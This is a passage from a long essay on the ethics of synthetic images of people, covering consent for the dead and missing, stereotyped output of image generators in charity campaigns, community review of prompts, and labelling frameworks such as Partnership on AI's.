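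Honest mistakes are easier to prevent. Hospitals can store synthetic images in a separate system from patients' records, and researchers can state in their papers how many images were synthetic and confirm that none were in the test set. Ktena and colleagues recommend tagging every synthetic image added to a database, especially if others may reuse it. Without a tag, another team could download the database, put a synthetic X-ray in its test set and count it as a real patient's.

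## Getting consent, including for the dead and the missing

A patient whose scan trained an image generator doesn't appear in the pictures it produces, but the pictures still depend on that patient. Most synthetic images of people depend on several others in the same way, so one signature on a release form is rarely enough. The people whose agreement may be at stake are:

- the person depicted, who may be alive, dead or missing
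- whoever lends a face or voice, such as the volunteers in *Welcome to Chechnya* or an actress who reads a script
- relatives, who may have to decide for somebody who can't, and who will live with the result
- the owners of the archive that holds the source photographs
- the people whose photographs trained the model

One person's permission doesn't replace another's. The owners of an archive can license a photograph of a dead woman, but that doesn't give them authority over the words a designer attributes to her.

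### What people need to know before they agree

An organisation has more to explain when it asks someone to agree to a synthetic portrait than when it asks them to pose for a photograph. The person is often agreeing before the portrait has been made, without the rough idea of the result that someone posing for a photographer has.

A request for consent should start with the purpose and the audience, described specifically enough that the person could refuse. "Raising awareness" is too vague, but "a two-minute film about domestic violence, for television and Instagram" is specific enough to decide on. Anyone who later wants to show the work to a new audience should ask again. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, created an AI likeness of him as part of their campaign for gun control. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*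 (2025), they first used it privately, to hear his voice again, and it later appeared on national television. A grandparent who was glad to hear his voice at home might not have wanted it broadcast.

People also need to know whether others may reuse the image, and whether the organisation may make new ones from the same material. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that consent given once can't settle this, because a likeness may later pass to relatives, change when a company updates its model, or reach people nobody expected. They examined the public documentation of 93 services, most of which create memorials or interactive likenesses of dead people and pets. Information about consent or authority was missing or vague for 82, and 53 relied on the uploader's word. Only 11 described a reasonably clear way to report impersonation or have content removed. The companies may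 have better unpublished procedures, but a charity that hires one of them shouldn't assume so.

How realistic an image will be is hard to describe, so people should see a test clip before they decide. The people in *Welcome to Chechnya* had the right to approve the method of disguise once it existed, and a bereaved family deserves the same chance to refuse after seeing the result.

Organisations should be especially frank about what they can do if someone withdraws consent. Before publication, they can promise to destroy everything. Afterwards, they can delete their own copies and ask partners to do the same, but they can't delete copies that strangers have saved. In March 2024, synthetic videos of dead Chinese celebrities, including Qiao Renliang, spread on short-video platforms. Qiao's father said nobody had consulted the family and he wanted the video removed. The content reportedly came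 down later, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that it had disappeared from the platforms altogether. A consent form could therefore say: "You can change your mind at any time. Once the film is out, we can delete it from our own pages but not from anybody else's."

### IAbuelas and Argentina's stolen children

Between 1976 and 1983, Argentina's military dictatorship killed or forcibly disappeared some 30,000 people. It also took about 500 children, some born to women in detention, and many grew up in families close to the regime. The grandmothers' organisation Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo has been looking for the children since 1977 and publishes an archive of photographs of the missing parents.

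In 2023 Santiago Barros, a publicist whose own family had been affected by the dictatorship, was struck by the lack of pictures of the stolen children alongside those of their parents. He used Midjourney to combine photographs of each couple from the archive and imagine their child as an adult. *AI project imagines adult faces of children who disappeared*, by the Associated Press journalist Calatrava, reports that the software produced two female and two male faces each time, and Barros chose the most realistic of each. He posted the portraits almost daily on an Instagram account called IAbuelas, a blend of the Spanish abbreviation for AI and the word for grandmothers. He wanted to prompt people over 46 who had doubts about their origins to look into them.

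Barros had not asked Abuelas or any other relatives before he started. *How much transparency does an artist need to provide*, a case study by the human rights group WITNESS for Partnership on AI, identifies three parties whose consent could have mattered: the organisation whose archive he used, the parents in the photographs and the missing children. The photographs were public, so he needed no licence. But relatives had presumably supplied them to help find real people, not to create imagined faces.

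The parents could not give consent, and the children could not be asked because nobody knows who they are. For such cases, WITNESS suggests contacting relatives or an estate to learn what the person might have wanted, as the group Propuesta Cívica did before making a deepfake of the murdered journalist Javier Valdez. WITNESS would not make consent compulsory, but would recommend it even for the artistic work that Partnership on AI exempts. Consulting Abuelas seems a modest thing to ask of Barros, because the group was easy to find and included people still searching for their relatives.

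About 300 of the missing children had still not been found in 2023 and were probably living under false identities. Unlike the dead, any of them could come across a stranger's face on Instagram beside the names of their real parents. They had no chance to refuse, which is a reason to take more care with the portraits and label them more clearly.

Descriptions of the labels differ. WITNESS found only the hashtags #ia and #midjourney in the captions and considered them inadequate. Calatrava reported a note on the posts calling the account an "unofficial artistic project" and warning that AI results could be inaccurate. Bañuelos Capistrán, in *Snapshots of What Might Have Been*, reports that Barros also stated that the portraits had no forensic value. The captions may have changed over time. In all of these versions, though, the warning was in the text and not in the picture, so anyone who saved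 a portrait saved it without the warning.

Abuelas thanked Barros for drawing attention to the search but warned that the project was "not scientific but artistic-playful" and that DNA testing was the "only infallible" method (Reuters, *AI imagines kids of victims kidnapped during Argentina dictatorship*, 2023). Some people had already contacted Abuelas by mistake to ask for portraits. Claudia Poblete, who recovered her identity in 2000, said that each face was only one of thousands of possibilities (Hyperallergic, *Can AI Help Find the Children of Argentina’s Desaparecidos?*). She worried that the portraits might raise false hopes in a family still searching.

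Barros's portraits can't identify anyone because brothers and sisters with the same parents can look quite different, and Midjourney does not model inheritance. It produces a plausible adult who shares some features with the parents' photographs. Matías Ayastuy saw a striking likeness between a portrait of his possible sister and his cousin. His reaction is moving, but the portrait was made from his own parents' faces, so some family resemblance was to be expected.

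A laboratory can test whether an adult is the child of missing parents by comparing the adult's DNA with that of surviving grandparents, aunts and uncles. This works because a child gets half of their DNA from each parent and, through them, about a quarter from each grandparent. Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo campaigned for the national genetic bank that stores the relatives' profiles. By mid-2023 the organisation had found 133 grandchildren.

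A portrait could still persuade somebody to take the test. The muralist Andy Riva, who has worked with Abuelas for 20 years, thinks that even a face that looks nothing like the real person might push someone with doubts to inquire. This is the strongest argument for the project, but a month after the launch nobody was known to have started the process because of a portrait. WITNESS knew of no reported harm, but feared that people might mistake the portraits for the children's real appearance, which could hinder the search.

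Barros later made the account private at Abuelas's request, but this could not remove the copies of the portraits that news organisations in several countries had published.

### "Listen to My Voice"

The makers of an Israeli campaign against domestic violence asked the victims' families first, and the next of kin approved the videos. For "Listen to My Voice", released in November 2021, the company D-ID animated photographs of five women whose partners had murdered them, and actresses supplied the voices. The Algemeiner's *'I Was Murdered'* (2021) describes how the likeness of Michal Sela names the husband who killed her in 2019 and urges women who are afraid of a jealous partner to confide in a friend and an expert before they leave. Sela's sister, Lili Ben Ami, burst into tears when she saw Sela's video, and described the campaign's aim as a "vaccine against violence".

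*The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025) analysed viewers' comments on the campaign. Most comments supported this use of deepfakes because of the importance of the cause and the force of the message. The realism of the videos helped viewers connect with the women but also led to basic misunderstandings of the technology. Commenters disagreed about whether a good cause could justify using a dead woman's likeness without her agreement.

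People who comment on a video may not be typical of those who watch it, and their approval is little evidence of what the five women would have wanted. The misunderstandings make that evidence weaker, since viewers who are confused about how the video came about can't fully judge whether it was right to make it. The comments also don't show that the videos helped anyone to leave a violent partner. Israel's welfare ministry reported 10% more calls to its domestic-violence helpline in 2021 than the year before, but the campaign appeared only near the end of 2021.

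The campaign's founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, says in CTech's *Generative AI for Good* that audiences should know what is real and what AI has made. Her organisation has since given voices to two children who had been held captive in Gaza. A child who comes home may disagree with what the synthetic version was made to say.

### Whether relatives can agree to words the dead never said

Families have long spoken for the dead. When a brother says at a funeral that his sister would have wanted everyone to dance, nobody objects, because the mourners know he is guessing. A synthetic likeness makes it harder to tell that a relative is guessing, because the dead person appears to be the one speaking.

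This problem arose in an Arizona court in 2025. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, showed a video that combined real recordings of her brother with a synthetic likeness speaking a script she had written. Her script had the likeness forgive Horcasitas and say that in another life the two could have been friends. The judge said he loved the video, called the forgiveness genuine and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years.

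On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the killer's conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the real footage. It considered the synthetic part unreliable because the video made what the victim's sister imagined appear to come directly from him, and disclosing that the video was artificial did not fix this.

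The other side had a reasonable case. According to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026), the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited the sister and was no different from other videos at such hearings. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said that no jury had seen the video and that the judge had mentioned it only once in about half an hour. She wanted to move the judge, and thinks families should have every opportunity to convey who a victim was. She is now prepared to read the same script in court herself.

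A campaign doesn't need to meet the same standard as a criminal court, which has to protect the defendant. But the judge knew the video was synthetic and still treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own. Viewers at home, who are paying less attention and have no lawyers to correct them, could easily do the same. Wales may be right about what her brother would have said, but nobody can confirm it.

In The Shotline, an American campaign from 2024, activists worked with families to recreate the voices of people who had died in shootings and used them to make political demands. Visitors to a website could send the recordings to their members of Congress. One recording begins "I'm a fourth-grader at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas". D&AD's *The Shotline* describes months of collaboration with the families, but also says, wrongly, that the project let the victims "call Congress themselves".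 In GZERO Media's *When AI can resurrect the dead*, one parent defends the method: "If we need to use creepy stuff to fix it, welcome to the creepy." *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) includes the recordings among projects that exploit the likeness of people who can't consent.

Parents make most decisions for a ten-year-old, so they have a strong claim to decide how others use the child's voice, but that doesn't mean they know what the child would have thought about gun laws. The script for Michal Sela is easier to defend, because a court had convicted her husband and it is hard to imagine her objecting to advice that might save another woman. The more a script depends on an attitude that only the dead person could have held, such as forgiveness or support for a law, the less a relative's consent can justify it.

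Using the person's real words removes part of the problem. A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic voice to read passages he had written. Elder (2023) notes in *Data After Death* that Bourdain's estate had given permission, but that most viewers couldn't detect the synthetic clips and many people criticised the film. A film-maker still needs to tell the audience that a recording is synthetic, even when the words are authentic and the estate has consented.

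Some critics would reject even a well-labelled version. Eisikovits and Feldman, in *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries*, think that bringing the dead back in such a concrete form disrespects them and our capacity to imagine. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything can harm a person who no longer exists. Burkett (2026) raises this question in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* about the actor Val Kilmer, who appears through generative AI in a film for which he never shot a scene. A campaigner doesn't have to settle it, because the living have interests too. Sela's daughter was an infant when her father killed her mother, and she may one day watch a video she had no say in.

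The safest course is to ask people while they are alive. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that a company could recreate his voice, and answered questions about his life. But his wife, Shi and DiFranzo point out, was unsure whether she would use the result, so his consent could not settle what would be good for her.

Murder victims have rarely left instructions about the use of their likeness. Relatives can speak in their own voices over real photographs and recordings, so that an audience still sees and hears the victim. If they choose a synthetic likeness, the script should keep to facts that records support, and the writer's name should stay on the screen while the likeness speaks. In Arizona, the judge heard the words as Pelkey's even though the writer was credited, so it is better for writers to read aloud any script that goes beyond those facts themselves.

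### Images of nobody

An organisation might hope to avoid questions of consent by inventing a person. According to adobo magazine, the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital-rights group, launched a TikTok campaign called Face of Courage in May 2024. Its designers generated a woman meant to look like an "everyday Filipina" and combined her with a real voice retelling survivors' accounts of abuse. Since she doesn't exist, it may seem that nobody needed to consent to the use of her face.

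A good reason to use an AI-generated face is that it exposes no identifiable person. A photograph of a real survivor could lead her abuser to her, or come up in a job interview ten years later. But an actress would protect the survivors just as well, and she could read the script, ask for changes and turn the job down. In either case, the survivors' consent to the use of their stories is still necessary, because an abuser may recognise one.

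The invented face depends on real people, because the model learned to make faces from photographs of people who mostly never heard about it. Each person's contribution to any one face is usually tiny and impossible to trace, and no charity could write to all of them. Their claim is mainly against the company that collected the pictures. A charity can still ask suppliers where their training pictures came from and prefer one that obtained permission. It should not upload a real woman's photograph as a starting point unless she has agreed.

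A generated face can also closely resemble a real person's. Generators sometimes reproduce a training image closely, as the tests on medical scans showed, and they can also produce a likeness by chance. Riva worried that some of the IAbuelas portraits might closely resemble people who were not stolen children. If a face will represent abuse or disease, it is worth running a reverse image search before publication and promising to replace the picture if a real person recognises herself, although these steps will not catch every likeness.

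The harder objection is that viewers generalise from the picture to a real group. The woman on TikTok is meant to seem typical, not to depict one particular Filipina, so her skin, clothes and accent affect how viewers picture abused women in the Philippines. No individual can consent to that on behalf of millions of people. A better test than consent is probably whether people from the group saw the picture early enough to change or stop it.

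IAbuelas shows what such people may notice. Poblete said that the software tended to give the faces European features that the real grandchildren, some of whose parents were Indigenous, might not have. Pedro Sandoval, a grandson whom Abuelas identified in 2006, at first welcomed the portraits but later came to a similar view. Barros replied that many of the disappeared had European ancestors. Many Argentines do, but he could have heard the criticism before he posted the first portrait instead of answering it after the portraits had spread.

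## Depicting poverty, illness and violence in charity campaigns

The European features that people noticed in the IAbuelas portraits probably reflect a general weakness of image generators, which fill in whatever a prompt leaves unspecified with details common in their training pictures. In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) trace the web's pictures of Africa to aid appeals, tourist sites and films such as *The Lion King*. A charity worker who types "a poor child in Africa" hasn't specified the country, the child's clothes or whether any parents are present, so the generator fills in those details from pictures like these.

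### What a generator adds to a short prompt

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with two commercial tools, one from Google and one from OpenAI, using four neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the images showed white people. Adding the word "poor" to a prompt may change this, since *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* cites research suggesting that generators associate the word with darker skin.

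Writing a more specific prompt helps less than one might expect. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. One prompt left a detail open ("a person sprinting on a track field"), one asked for the stereotype (a Black sprinter) and one asked for the opposite (a white sprinter). The team made three images per prompt with the generator Qwen-Image, and other AI models judged what each image showed.

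When the prompt left the detail open, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. In scenes where all three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype, asking for the stereotype worked 97% of the time. Asking for the opposite worked only 54% of the time and still produced the stereotype in 31% of cases. For example, every image generated for "a woman mover helping with relocation" showed a man.

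Dai and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only scenes in which Qwen-Image's pictures leaned towards the stereotype, about 39% of those they tried. They couldn't reliably measure contrasts between rich and poor, so their evidence about poverty is indirect. A better generator doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 followed the open prompts almost perfectly, but it produced the most stereotyped images of the four generators they compared.

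AI-generated pictures of illness can also misrepresent who gets a disease. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) used four tools to generate 9,060 images of patients with 29 diseases. White people made up 87% of Adobe's patients, 78% of Midjourney's, 68% of Bing's and 28% of Meta's, compared with about 20% of real patients. The tools did not substantially over-represent other groups among the 15 stigmatised diseases, though a critic of charity advertising might have expected them to. Adobe's and Meta's tools also depicted women with prostate cancer, which Wiegand and colleagues suspect came from clumsy attempts to correct bias. A health charity therefore has to check that its images reflect who actually gets the disease.

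### The 2023 experiment

The best-known test of charity imagery is older and much rougher. In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse the familiar picture of a white doctor saving African children. The Ethox Centre at Oxford says that they used version 5.1 of Midjourney, which had come out that May, and published their commentary in The Lancet Global Health in August. Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) gives the counts:

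- The team asked for Black African doctors caring for white suffering children and got more than 350 images. The children were almost always Black, and in 22 images the doctors were white.
- "HIV patient receiving care" produced 150 images, 148 with Black patients and two with white ones.
- Requests for traditional African healers helping white children produced 152 images. In 25 of them, white men wore beads and bold African prints. Only one showed a Black healer with a white child, who was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces.

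A simpler prompt, "doctors help children in Africa", produced some images with giraffes and elephants beside the doctors, and one in which the doctor was an elephant.

Midjourney could produce Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed when the team asked for both in one picture. Generators of that period often confused the features of two people in the same image, so some of the failures may have had little to do with race. The team didn't test how often requests for white doctors and Black children would fail, and Alenichev said he wasn't designing a rigorous study. Dai and colleagues did test requests in both directions, and their results suggest that stereotypes make a difference.

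Alenichev has kept trying. Sadki, who leads an AI programme at the Geneva Learning Foundation, describes a February 2026 panel where Alenichev showed a complicated prompt that finally produced the scene he wanted. As he generated more versions, the doctor became white again and the children became Black.

The Nigerian film-maker Malik Afegbua had more success by giving Midjourney pictures as well as words. Michigan Public reports that he wanted elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and at first got "tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He then added about 40 reference pictures, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, and retouched some of them. The results showed old people in rich fabrics striding down a catwalk. This took far more effort than typing a sentence, so a charity using AI to save time would be tempted to skip it.

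### Charities that published synthetic suffering

The World Health Organization (WHO) used Midjourney to make images for an anti-tobacco campaign. One showed a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". WHO told the American broadcaster NPR that it had used synthetic images to avoid exposing real children to tobacco products or stigmatising them with language about starvation. Most of the series showed real farmers and their families, and WHO agreed that synthetic images can spread stereotypes. WHO had good reasons not to photograph a real child, but they don't explain why the invented child had to be dirty, alone and photorealistic.

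Two years later, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) named the trend "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*. Alenichev had by then collected over 100 synthetic images from charity campaigns, according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. When the Guardian investigated in October 2025, Alenichev told the newspaper that organisations were drawn to such pictures "because it's cheap and you don't need to bother with consent and everything".

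Plan International, a children's charity, used synthetic images in a campaign against child marriage. In 2024, Alenichev and colleagues, critics of such images, attributed the interest of Plan International, Amnesty, WHO and the British charity Charity Right to some mix of lower costs, speed, anonymity for vulnerable people and not needing consent forms. Anonymity is the most persuasive of these reasons for a campaign about girls forced to marry, though a drawing would also provide it.

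The United Nations published a video with synthetic "re-enactments" of sexual violence in war. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* reports that the UN took it down after the Guardian contacted it, while a Plan video with synthetic images stayed online. The UN has since restricted such material in its peacekeeping work. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *SOP on Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) warns that it can mislead audiences, repeat harmful stereotypes and damage trust in the UN. Its rules also cover training materials and other internal uses.

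Charities can buy finished AI-generated images from stock-image websites without writing a prompt. PetaPixel found scores of synthetic images by searching for "poverty" on Adobe Stock and Freepik. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, blamed customer demand and compared resisting it to "trying to dry the ocean". But Freepik can decide which images to accept and which to show first. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, points out that the sites clearly label these images as synthetic, so buyers aren't deceived. Donors will see that label only if the charity includes it with the image.

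### What people wrote under the pictures

The University of East Anglia published a broader study, *Artificial Authenticity*, in March 2026. David Girling and Deborah Adesina analysed 171 synthetic images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty, Plan, WHO and the wildlife charity WWF, together with more than 400 public comments about the campaigns. Nearly 70% of the images were photorealistic. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many showing children, followed by the environment with 35 and human rights with 32.

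Fewer than one in five comments (80) engaged with the cause itself. Another 141 were about the ethics of AI and whether the pictures were authentic, and 122 criticised their technical quality. WWF Denmark annoyed people by promoting sustainability with software that uses a lot of energy. But some commenters welcomed synthetic images as a way to protect vulnerable people from exploitation.

The organisations had labelled 85% of the images but still drew criticism. In the unlabelled campaigns, commenters scrutinised the pictures and argued about whether they were real. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) quotes the report as calling the missing labels a "direct breach" of transparency. The report also warned that people might donate because they mistook fabricated evidence for documentary evidence.

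The study did not measure donations, and testing how the images affect them would require experiments. Comments are also a weak guide to what most viewers think, because people who write them may be unusually annoyed by AI or interested in it, and many may never have given to the charity. A visible label can also prompt comments about AI from people who would otherwise have scrolled past. Measuring how far AI distracted people from the cause would require the same count of comments under comparable real photographs, because people argue about other matters there too.

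*Artificial authenticity*, an article from Bond, the British network of aid organisations, says that stylised pictures tended to be received better than photorealistic ones. That is another reason to prefer a drawing, though the organisations chose the styles and may have used drawings for less contentious subjects.

### What charity staff say they do

The Saltways, a company that makes films for charities, surveyed 116 people in communications and fundraising at British charities between November 2025 and January 2026, and interviewed 11 (Bracegirdle, 2026, *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery*). Just over 55% had no plans to use synthetic images. Nineteen organisations were using them, three regularly, and ten more were considering it. Eighteen had tried them and stopped. Bracegirdle thinks these charities ran into problems that outweighed the benefits,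 but some may simply have disliked the pictures.

According to Charity Digital, 56% of organisations using synthetic images did not consistently label them. This figure and the 85% labelling rate in the East Anglia study measure different things. Girling and Adesina counted images, so one large charity that labelled a long series could raise their percentage a good deal. The Saltways survey counted organisations, and its 56% represents about 11 of only 19 users. The East Anglia researchers could also include only images they knew were synthetic, so they could easily have missed a convincing, unlabelled picture that a small charity's staff could admit to using in a survey.

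The survey also has weaknesses. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer, and the Saltways sells an alternative to synthetic images. Cordy, in *AI-Generated Imagery Guidelines for Charities*, notes that regular use was highest among charities with one to ten staff, but the whole sample included only three regular users, so this is weak evidence of a pattern. Together, the two studies suggest that the published synthetic images researchers can find usually have labels, and that an unknown number are published without any.

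Staff most often said they used AI to protect the privacy of people, especially children and survivors of abuse. Bracegirdle's *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone* (2026) argues that replacing a real person with a synthetic one does not protect them, because the substitute comes from decades of possibly biased pictures. This argument confuses two kinds of harm, since a synthetic face does stop an abusive husband from recognising his wife in an appeal, even though it doesn't stop the appeal from giving a false idea of women like her.

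Her point about retouching is more convincing. Charities were using AI to extend the edges of photographs, change the lighting and remove backgrounds, but did not think of this as using AI. A woman who agreed to be photographed in her kitchen may not want the kitchen removed. She probably hasn't agreed to let staff upload her picture to a company that may train its models on it, either.

The Saltways also published free guidelines that sort uses by risk. Depicting vulnerable people is high-risk. Bracegirdle sees little danger in abstract illustrations or graphics that nobody could mistake for photographs. She suggests that, before publishing an image, a charity ask itself whether it would be comfortable with supporters seeing exactly how and why it made the image, and she recommends sharing the prompt. These steps would deter a charity from typing "starving child, tears, dirty face", but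 a respectable prompt can still produce a stereotyped picture.

### Whether the software is to blame

Sadki agrees that these images are harmful but thinks critics are wrong to blame the technology. Aid organisations were sending photographers to find miserable children long before Midjourney existed, and an organisation with colonial attitudes will produce colonial pictures whether it hires a photographer or uses cheap software. On this view, a ban would let large charities look reformed while they went back to staging the same scenes with cameras. It would hurt small local groups more, because social media platforms show fewer people the posts of organisations that can't produce a constant supply of pictures.

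Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. A study in The Lancet Global Health in January 2023 examined roughly 1,000 real photographs used by the World Bank and other organisations. In PetaPixel's *People of Color* (2023), the study's researchers say that people from poorer countries were photographed in distress or during medical examinations, while pictures from richer countries were often staged with actors. At the 2026 panel, Alenichev himself said that anyone who wants charities to publish their prompts should also ask for the briefs they send to photographers, which often contain "quite charged language". He also criticised large charities that now refuse on ethical grounds to use AI after filling the training data with their own old pictures.

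But image generators do make some problems worse. A mother can tell a photographer to stop, or to wait until she has washed her son's face, and a good photographer may come back with a picture that contradicts the brief. Generating an image involves no such encounter with the people it represents, and in some scenes the software produces the stereotype even when the user asks for the opposite. It also takes only seconds to produce images that used to require a flight. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) warns that stereotyped synthetic images may end up in the training data for later models and make those models more biased.

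Sadki's argument against a ban is also weaker than it first appears. One organisation can sensibly refuse synthetic pictures of people, as Gavi does, without imposing that rule on a village clinic. A small group that needs cheap pictures doesn't need photorealistic images of starving children. Kate Kardol, a fundraising consultant on the same panel, asks charities that rely on pictures of crying children whether they have data showing that these raise more money or are only assuming it.

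If old habits are a large part of the problem, real and synthetic images should meet the same standard. Health Action International took this approach in 2025. It added a section on AI to its image policy and kept the principle that all its images should be equitable, accurate and "serve to counter stereotypes".

### A review by the people depicted

The East Anglia study recommends that local communities help write the prompts and approve the final pictures. The right to reject a picture matters more than helping with the wording, because better prompts may not prevent harmful pictures. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes research in which disabled people helped write the prompts, but the generators still often produced harmful stereotypes, defaulted to white people and got details wrong.

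Suppose a charity that supports people taking HIV medicine at a clinic in Kisumu, Kenya, wants a picture for a leaflet, but none of the patients wants to be photographed. The charity pays six of them to act as reviewers and agrees in writing that they can reject any or all of the pictures. The reviewers describe a normal visit before anyone generates an image, so that a draft can't influence what they say.

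| Prompt | What the generator returns | What the reviewers say |
|---|---|---|
| "HIV patient in Africa receiving care" | A thin woman on a bare bed, with a white doctor leaning over her | Nobody lies down. They collect tablets and go back to work. The staff are Kenyan. |
| "A Kenyan woman collecting HIV tablets from a Kenyan nurse at a clinic in Kisumu" | A photorealistic scene with peeling walls and a queue of sad people | The walls are clean and the nurse has a computer. Visitors might think this is a photograph of a real patient. |
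| "Flat-colour drawing. A Kenyan shopkeeper in her forties laughs with a Kenyan nurse, who hands her a paper bag across a desk with a computer. Clean room, nobody else" | A neat drawing of two beaming women | It looks like an advertisement. Collecting tablets is boring. Many of the patients are men. |
| "Flat-colour drawing. A Kenyan bus driver in his forties, in work clothes, checks his watch while a Kenyan nurse puts tablets in a paper bag. Desk with a computer, clean room, nobody else" | A slightly impatient man at a desk | Five approve. One asks for a plainer bag, because neighbours might recognise the clinic's. |

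The first prompt left almost everything to the generator, but by the last one the reviewers had decided the man's job, his mood and the state of the room. Their objection to the third picture matters as much as their objection to the first, because a charity anxious to avoid showing misery can easily show false cheerfulness instead.

The charity should expect to throw away many drafts. If a prompt contradicted three strong stereotypes, and the generator followed each request 54% of the time, independently of the others, only about 16% of the images would get all three right (0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54). The real figure will vary with the generator and the scene, but the calculation shows why staff shouldn't lower their standards after one disappointing draft. They can also upload a photograph of the empty consulting room, much as Afegbua supplied his own pictures. If the reviewers are still unhappy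 after an agreed number of rounds, the charity should hire a Kenyan illustrator.

Naming the stereotype in advance also helps. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes by automatically rewriting prompts and adjusting how the generator processed them. When they specified which stereotype a prompt would evoke, a combined score for bias and accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points, compared with at most 2.9 when the software looked it up. People who live with a stereotype can usually name it at once, which is a practical reason to include them from the start.

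These six reviewers get their medicine from the clinic, so they may not feel free to criticise its charity. Somebody from outside should run the sessions, and the reviewers should vote in private. If two of the six find a picture insulting, it shouldn't go out merely because the other four don't mind it.

Depicting violence calls for a gentler process. The detainees behind *Exhibit A-i* found it painful to correct pictures of what had happened to them, and a survivor of rape shouldn't have to tell a designer what is wrong with a draft of the attack. The picture may not need to show the attack. Bracegirdle describes an anonymous film about domestic abuse that the Saltways made with the British charity Staying Put. The woman whose story it told looked at several visual styles before animation began, and worked on the storyboard with the film-makers. A charity using an image generator could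 likewise let the survivor decide from rough sketches what to show before anyone writes a prompt.

A campaign can mislead even if every picture in it passes such a review. One drawing of a child alone may be fair, but 20 of them suggest that children in that country have no parents. Once a year, the charity could show the reviewers every image it has published, including photographs, and ask them to count how many people are alone, crying or waiting for help. It could then ask the same reviewers to correct the brief for the next photographer.

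## Labelling an image for people and for machines

An image can satisfy everyone it represents and still mislead other viewers about where it came from. Preventing that takes a visible label for viewers and machine-readable marks for software. Both have to survive on phones and platforms the publisher doesn't control.

### The Partnership on AI framework

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, media organisations, universities and campaign groups, divides responsibility for synthetic media among three groups:

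- Builders make the tools. They should explain what the tools can do and what risks they carry, publish rules for using them, and do their best to add machine-readable marks to the output.
- Creators make or commission the images. They should explain how they obtained consent and disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them "changes the way the content is perceived".
- Distributors are publishers, broadcasters and social media platforms. They should disclose synthetic content that they have confidently detected, publish a policy, and act promptly if they find that they have spread something harmful.

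A charity that generates a picture and puts it on its website is both a creator and a distributor, so it should get consent from the people depicted for distributing the picture as well as for creating it. For example, a survivor who let a charity make a film for a staff training day may not want it on YouTube.

The framework is voluntary, and Partnership on AI does not audit or certify anyone. Instead, each of its 18 supporters wrote a case study, and the BBC's and CBC's accounts of hiding faces come from theirs. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, drew recommendations from all 18. They mainly advise that labels give context, such as who made the picture, from what source and with which tool, instead of stating only that AI was involved. They want prominent labels on high-risk content and subtler ones elsewhere, and think real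 photographs should also carry information about their origin. They also advise organisations to test their labels on different audiences and publish a policy with specific examples. On consent, they recommend asking even when a photograph is already public, and consulting relatives or advocacy groups when the person is dead or missing, which Santiago Barros did not do before starting IAbuelas.

The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. The case studies come from organisations that had already signed up to the framework, some of which sell synthetic media tools. Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge that the sample is limited. The cases are better evidence of what organisations found workable than of which labels viewers understand.

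Not every use of AI needs a prominent label. Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* separates material uses, such as creating photorealistic scenes or showing people saying things they never said, from immaterial ones, such as removing digital noise. In May 2024, Meta introduced the label "Made with AI", but found that it was being applied to content with only minor AI edits and later switched to the vaguer "AI info". A practical test is whether the edit changes what viewers would conclude. Removing a speck of dust from a woman's portrait doesn't, but removing her kitchen may, because the kitchen shows how she lives. Even colour correction can be material, for example if it changes a politician's skin colour.

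Artists have a stronger reason than charities to want an unobtrusive label. Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, argued in its case study that openly labelling a character's voice as synthetic could spoil a drama. Leibowicz and Cardona (*From Principles to Practices*, 2024) nevertheless think creative work should be labelled, because such work can cause unintended harm. The soft halo in *Welcome to Chechnya* shows that a label can be part of the work.

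Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* describes an unlabelled AI-generated video of the South African flag burning, which a political party distributed in May 2024, weeks before the country's general election. Voters were outraged, and the president called the video treasonous. Partnership on AI thinks a label could have reduced the backlash. But some people were presumably angry that the party showed the flag burning at all, and a label would not have changed that.

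### Writing and placing a visible label

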